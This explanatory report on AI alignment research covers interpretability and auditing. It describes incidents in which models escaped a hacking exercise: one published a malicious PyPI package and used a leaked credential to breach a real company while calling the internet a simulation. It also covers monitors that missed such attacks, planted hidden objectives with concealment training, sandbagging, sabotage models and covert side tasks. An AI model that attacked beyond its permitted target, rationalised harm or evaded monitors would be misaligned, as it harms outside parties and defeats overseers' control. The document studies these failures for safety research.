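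In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic's researchers tested that claim by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results its tools had returned, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

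They also edited the transcript to add signs that the system was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to the package, and let the model continue. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

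These experiments support Anthropic's conclusion that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task. They require rerunning the model on edited text, but not reading its activations.

### What the internal evidence added

The researchers then looked for signs that Mythos 5 represented the systems as real while describing them as simulated. They used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in ordinary text.

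In 234 actions, the model called the environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

Both results suggest unspoken doubt, but neither establishes it. The gap between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. One description stated that a real payment page had loaded, which might reflect how the page looked rather than a belief about whether it was part of the exercise. To interpret the 19%, we would also need to know how often the autoencoder gives such descriptions when a model has no reason for doubt. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

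The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. In 103 of them (about 4%), repeated descriptions of the model's activations mentioned rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these descriptions may just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

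Anthropic asked a second model, an unreleased research model that had broken into an outside company's system, whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 210 answers, the model said no but carried on with its task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of these answers showed a stable sign of rationalisation. Answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped showed no reliable sign of it. This contrast makes the sign more credible, but it appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers where one might expect it.

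In the third case, simpler evidence was enough. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target, and its chain of thought openly called the site real. The researchers replayed the attack with different clues:

| Change to the transcript | Runs that acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
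| Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Message from the user that access is prohibited | 0% |

The attack depended on whether the model treated it as authorised, not on whether the target seemed real. The researchers established this without using activations.

The internal evidence gave Anthropic another reason to distrust what Mythos 5 wrote, but the other evidence already supports the conclusion that the model's reasoning was biased. Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, even though a chain of thought had misled it in its first report. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

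They also did not find a definite cause in training. The best clue came from training a second version of Mythos 5 on more exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, such as giving up when a task is legitimately blocked. The second version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

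### Would monitors have caught the attacks?

Anthropic also tested existing monitors on the transcripts of the three attacks. One monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it classified the environment as simulated based on the chain of thought. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the research model's attack only because the chain of thought described the harm, and it flagged nothing when given only the actions and their results. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought, but this would produce more false alarms.

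Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which are meant to stop users from misusing Claude, would have blocked all three sessions. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Probe scores for the models' actions alone were above the threshold on more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many turns before the model had reached the internet.

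The probes detected hacking, but the exercise had asked for it. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much. A monitor for such tests has to detect when an attack leaves its permitted target. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch behaviour like this. A network log can also record connections outside the exercise, whatever the model has written or represented about them.

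## Can interpretability show what objective a model has learned?

A monitor can halt an attack without revealing the model's objective, which affects what the model will do in its next task. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that a network's learned objective, the one it actually pursues, may differ from what its training rewarded. A simple video game shows why good behaviour in training cannot rule out such a difference.

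### The coin and the wall

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents (programs that choose actions) to play the game and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

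When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. It still dodged obstacles, so it had kept its skill. Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases like this, where an agent acts capably in a new situation but earns little reward because it seems to be pursuing a different goal.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide the problem, because a character running right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the difference.

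Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. In a replication by another group, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. But developers can only vary the coin's position if they realise it matters.

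Langosco and colleagues express the inference from behaviour to objective with Bayes' rule:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

Here τ is a record of what the agent did, and R is an objective it might have. P(R) is how probable we thought that objective was beforehand, and P(τ | R) is how probable the record would be if the agent had that objective. Suppose we start out thinking "coin" and "right" are equally likely. Both predict the same run in every training level, so after 100,000 levels the odds are still 1 to 1. Then we move the coin. If an agent that goes right would miss it half the time, and an agent that seeks it would miss it 5% of the time, one miss makes "right" ten times as probable as "coin". Misses in two levels make it a hundred times as probable.

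Until the coin moves, the answer depends entirely on our prior assumptions about which objectives training tends to produce. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitutes that are simpler or more common than the intended objective, but they concede that these expectations are hard to turn into useful probabilities.

Moving the coin also distinguishes only between the two objectives we thought of. The agent might have been heading for the wall instead of going right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

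### What would count as finding an objective

Looking inside the network might be quicker than inventing a test for every rival objective. In CoinRun, the obvious place to look was the agent's critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor, the part that chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Gradient maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

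The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but when the wall was permeable, the actor kept going. The agent was therefore not trying to reach the wall, and taking the critic's estimate to be the agent's goal would have led to the wrong conclusion.

An internal quantity can therefore look like a goal without guiding what the model does. To count as a learned objective, a representation should meet two conditions:

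- It predicts the model's choices in new situations, including some where rival objectives recommend different actions.
- Altering it changes those choices to the ones that the altered objective would recommend.

The critic's estimate fails the first condition, since it predicts that the agent will stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. For a representation of the target colour in this agent's network to meet the second condition, changing it from yellow to red should send the agent to the red line.

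Researchers can easily mistake a language model's belief for an objective. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in their experiment with odd and even numbers, this altered both what Claude Opus 4.6 represented about its situation and which number it chose. The change in choice suggests that the prospect of reward had been influencing the model, but not that the model pursues reward in general. The choice also depended on small details of the prompt, such as the size of the promised reward, so it is weak evidence of a stable objective.

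### A game with a known answer

Testing whether auditors can identify a model's objective requires someone to know what that objective is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective they had chosen and to hide it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges.

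As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the training had two stages:

1. The model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, learned from a collection of text that included invented documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were innocuous, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, and some were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor.
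2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it answered users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

The resulting model had dozens of odd habits with a single objective behind them. The five preferences left out of the second stage help distinguish that objective from the habits. They should appear if the model pursues whatever it believes reward models rate highly, but it would have no reason to show them if it had merely learned 47 habits.

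Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Marks and colleagues also introduced a way to get past the concealment by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A model that has learned to conceal information as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

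Access to the training data explains much of the success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier wins in this game depended crucially on that access. The data contained the invented documents, so an auditor could read about the preferences by searching for the right words.

People cannot play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic's researchers replaced them with AI agents in July 2025. One of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* held hundreds of conversations with test models in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In the original game, automated auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly an elaborate way to search for revealing text.

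### Auditors that read descriptions of activations

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with their natural language autoencoders. They trained these, and a sparse autoencoder for comparison, only on generic text. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the 2025 paper. To win, the auditor had to show that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors of reward models, not just list the habits.

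In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations throughout the answer and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but auditors did not find one for the general idea of a reward model's bias.

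This is real progress on a hard version of the game, but the auditors had help they might not have with an unfamiliar model. The researchers trained the tool on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. They also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it.

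It is also unclear how much of the descriptions' information came from the activations and how much from the verbalizer itself. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under study, so it had also learned the contents of the invented Oxford paper. It might have detected chocolate in the activations and added the connection to reward models from what it had already learned. This hardly matters to an auditor who needs a lead, because the lead is correct. But to win, auditors needed only evidence of the information stored in the model. They did not have to alter that information and show that the recipes changed, which the second condition for a learned objective would require.

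Auditors who could search only the text from the first stage of training often found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. Auditors who could also search the data from later training did worse, because they assumed the fault came from that data and mostly searched there. The autoencoder did raise these auditors' success rate.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

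A method that works on one planted objective might work only because of how the researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers taught each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of answers that don't reveal the behaviour or a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

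The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model, and in most versions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Answers that begin with chosen words, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
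| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. In each, a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the auditor the results. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, these techniques were no better than ordinary conversation.

The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

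| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Examples only | Roughly none |
| Documents | Stronger method | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger method | 3.8 points lower |

These averages include steering towards honesty, which hindered the audits because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and auditors spent their time on these false leads. Activation oracles did better. In the models that were easiest to audit, for example, conversation alone exposed scepticism about laws on AI in 1 of 16 runs, the sparse autoencoder in 8 and activation oracles in 14. But two of the tools that generate prompts exposed it in 15.

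Auditors also failed to use some of the evidence they had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but auditors kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think auditors may make better use of such evidence as they become more capable. Their comparison does not include natural language autoencoders.

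Prompting is not always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and others in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Also, most of the 14 behaviours are habits. An auditor who discovers that a model flatters everyone still does not know whether it does so to win their approval, to earn reward or for no further purpose.

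### What the games leave out

The auditors in these games knew that there was something to find. In a real audit there may be nothing, so developers need to know how often auditors wrongly flag a benign model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two benign ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment. Two benign models are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate. A procedure that wrongly flagged 30% of benign models would still clear both about half the time.

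False alarms matter more when a method has to run many times. If each run has a 12% chance of finding the objective, and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 72% chance of finding it at least once. The developer would then have ten reports, most of them wrong or inconclusive, without knowing the true objective. The developer could use the conditions for a learned objective to choose between the reports, because each report's theory should predict choices that the developer can test.

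A planted objective may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network's representations, whereas a fault that arises in ordinary training might be more diffuse. Marks's model was also trained on documents that described its objective. The CoinRun agent learned to go right from levels that were all individually correct, so a search of its training data would find no faulty example. An objective that a language model acquires by accident could likewise come from individually correct examples, and the model might be unable to describe it.

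### What it would take to prove absence

One good lead can be enough for auditors to find a bad objective, but to conclude that a model doesn't have one, they need to know how likely they would have been to find it. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad objective, and that our audit never reports one that isn't there. If the audit finds 13% of bad objectives, a clean result lowers the chance only from 10% to 8.8%. If it finds 90% of them, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.1%.

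Developers can measure a detection rate only on models whose objectives they know, and these are mostly models they have deliberately trained to have bad objectives. To apply the rate to a new model, they have to assume that its objective is no harder to find than the planted ones. A more capable model might also be better at hiding an objective, so the rate could no longer hold for the models where detection matters most.

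Proving that a model has no bad objective would take more than a high detection rate. It would require defining a bad objective precisely enough to check for it, and accounting for everything in the network that can affect the model's choices, because an objective could be in whatever the account leaves out. No existing tool comes close to this for a large language model. Even a natural language autoencoder's descriptions omit much of what is in the activations, and each covers only one position in one layer. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

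The account would also have to hold for untested inputs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues a bad goal in most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on certain inputs. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked in several sessions with the same memory file. An auditor who examined the model's activations during a first session might find no trace of this behaviour. Anthropic suggests measuring coherence by the share of possible inputs that trigger misaligned computation, which would require perfect interpretability. It adds that even then, people might not always be able to tell which reasoning counts as misaligned.

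### The risk report on Claude Mythos Preview

In November 2024 Anthropic sketched three hypothetical arguments for ruling out the risk that a powerful model is misaligned. It makes weaker claims in its April 2026 report, where it judges the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models" and says it believes the model has no dangerous coherent goals.

The report bases its judgement of the model's alignment on several sources of evidence: an alignment audit, trial use inside the company, checks on training data and training tasks, experience with earlier models, and tests of how well the model can act covertly. Interpretability is not listed separately, but in discussing earlier models, Anthropic writes that it is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of work it has done on the internals of recent ones. That wording presents the work as a supplement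 to a conclusion Anthropic had reached on other grounds.

Internal methods have a larger role in dealing with evaluation awareness. Suppressing the model's representations of being tested had about the same modest effect as in Opus 4.6, and it made little difference to deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. From this result and evidence from real use, Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have undermined its assessment. But Anthropic treats real use as the main safeguard, and it acknowledges having no direct evidence that suppression would reliably expose any misalignment. It also did not use suppression in its most realistic tests.

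Much of the case depends instead on the model's limited ability to keep secrets. A model with a coherent hidden goal would have to conceal it across an enormous amount of work, and Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos Preview could not do so reliably. In one test, models try to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, while earlier models almost never succeeded. Anthropic is moderately confident in this argument, but the argument will weaken if later models get better at keeping secrets. Anthropic would then have to rely more on evidence from a model's internals.

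The report also lists what Anthropic calls proxy misalignment, which closely resembles the CoinRun case. Training examples that are each harmless together teach a model the wrong lesson, so checking the examples does not reveal the problem. Anthropic expects this to be less severe than other kinds of misalignment because it sees no reason why the resulting behaviour would be coherent, strategic or covert. Like the starting odds in the CoinRun calculation, this expectation is a judgement about what training tends to produce, made without reading the objective from the model.
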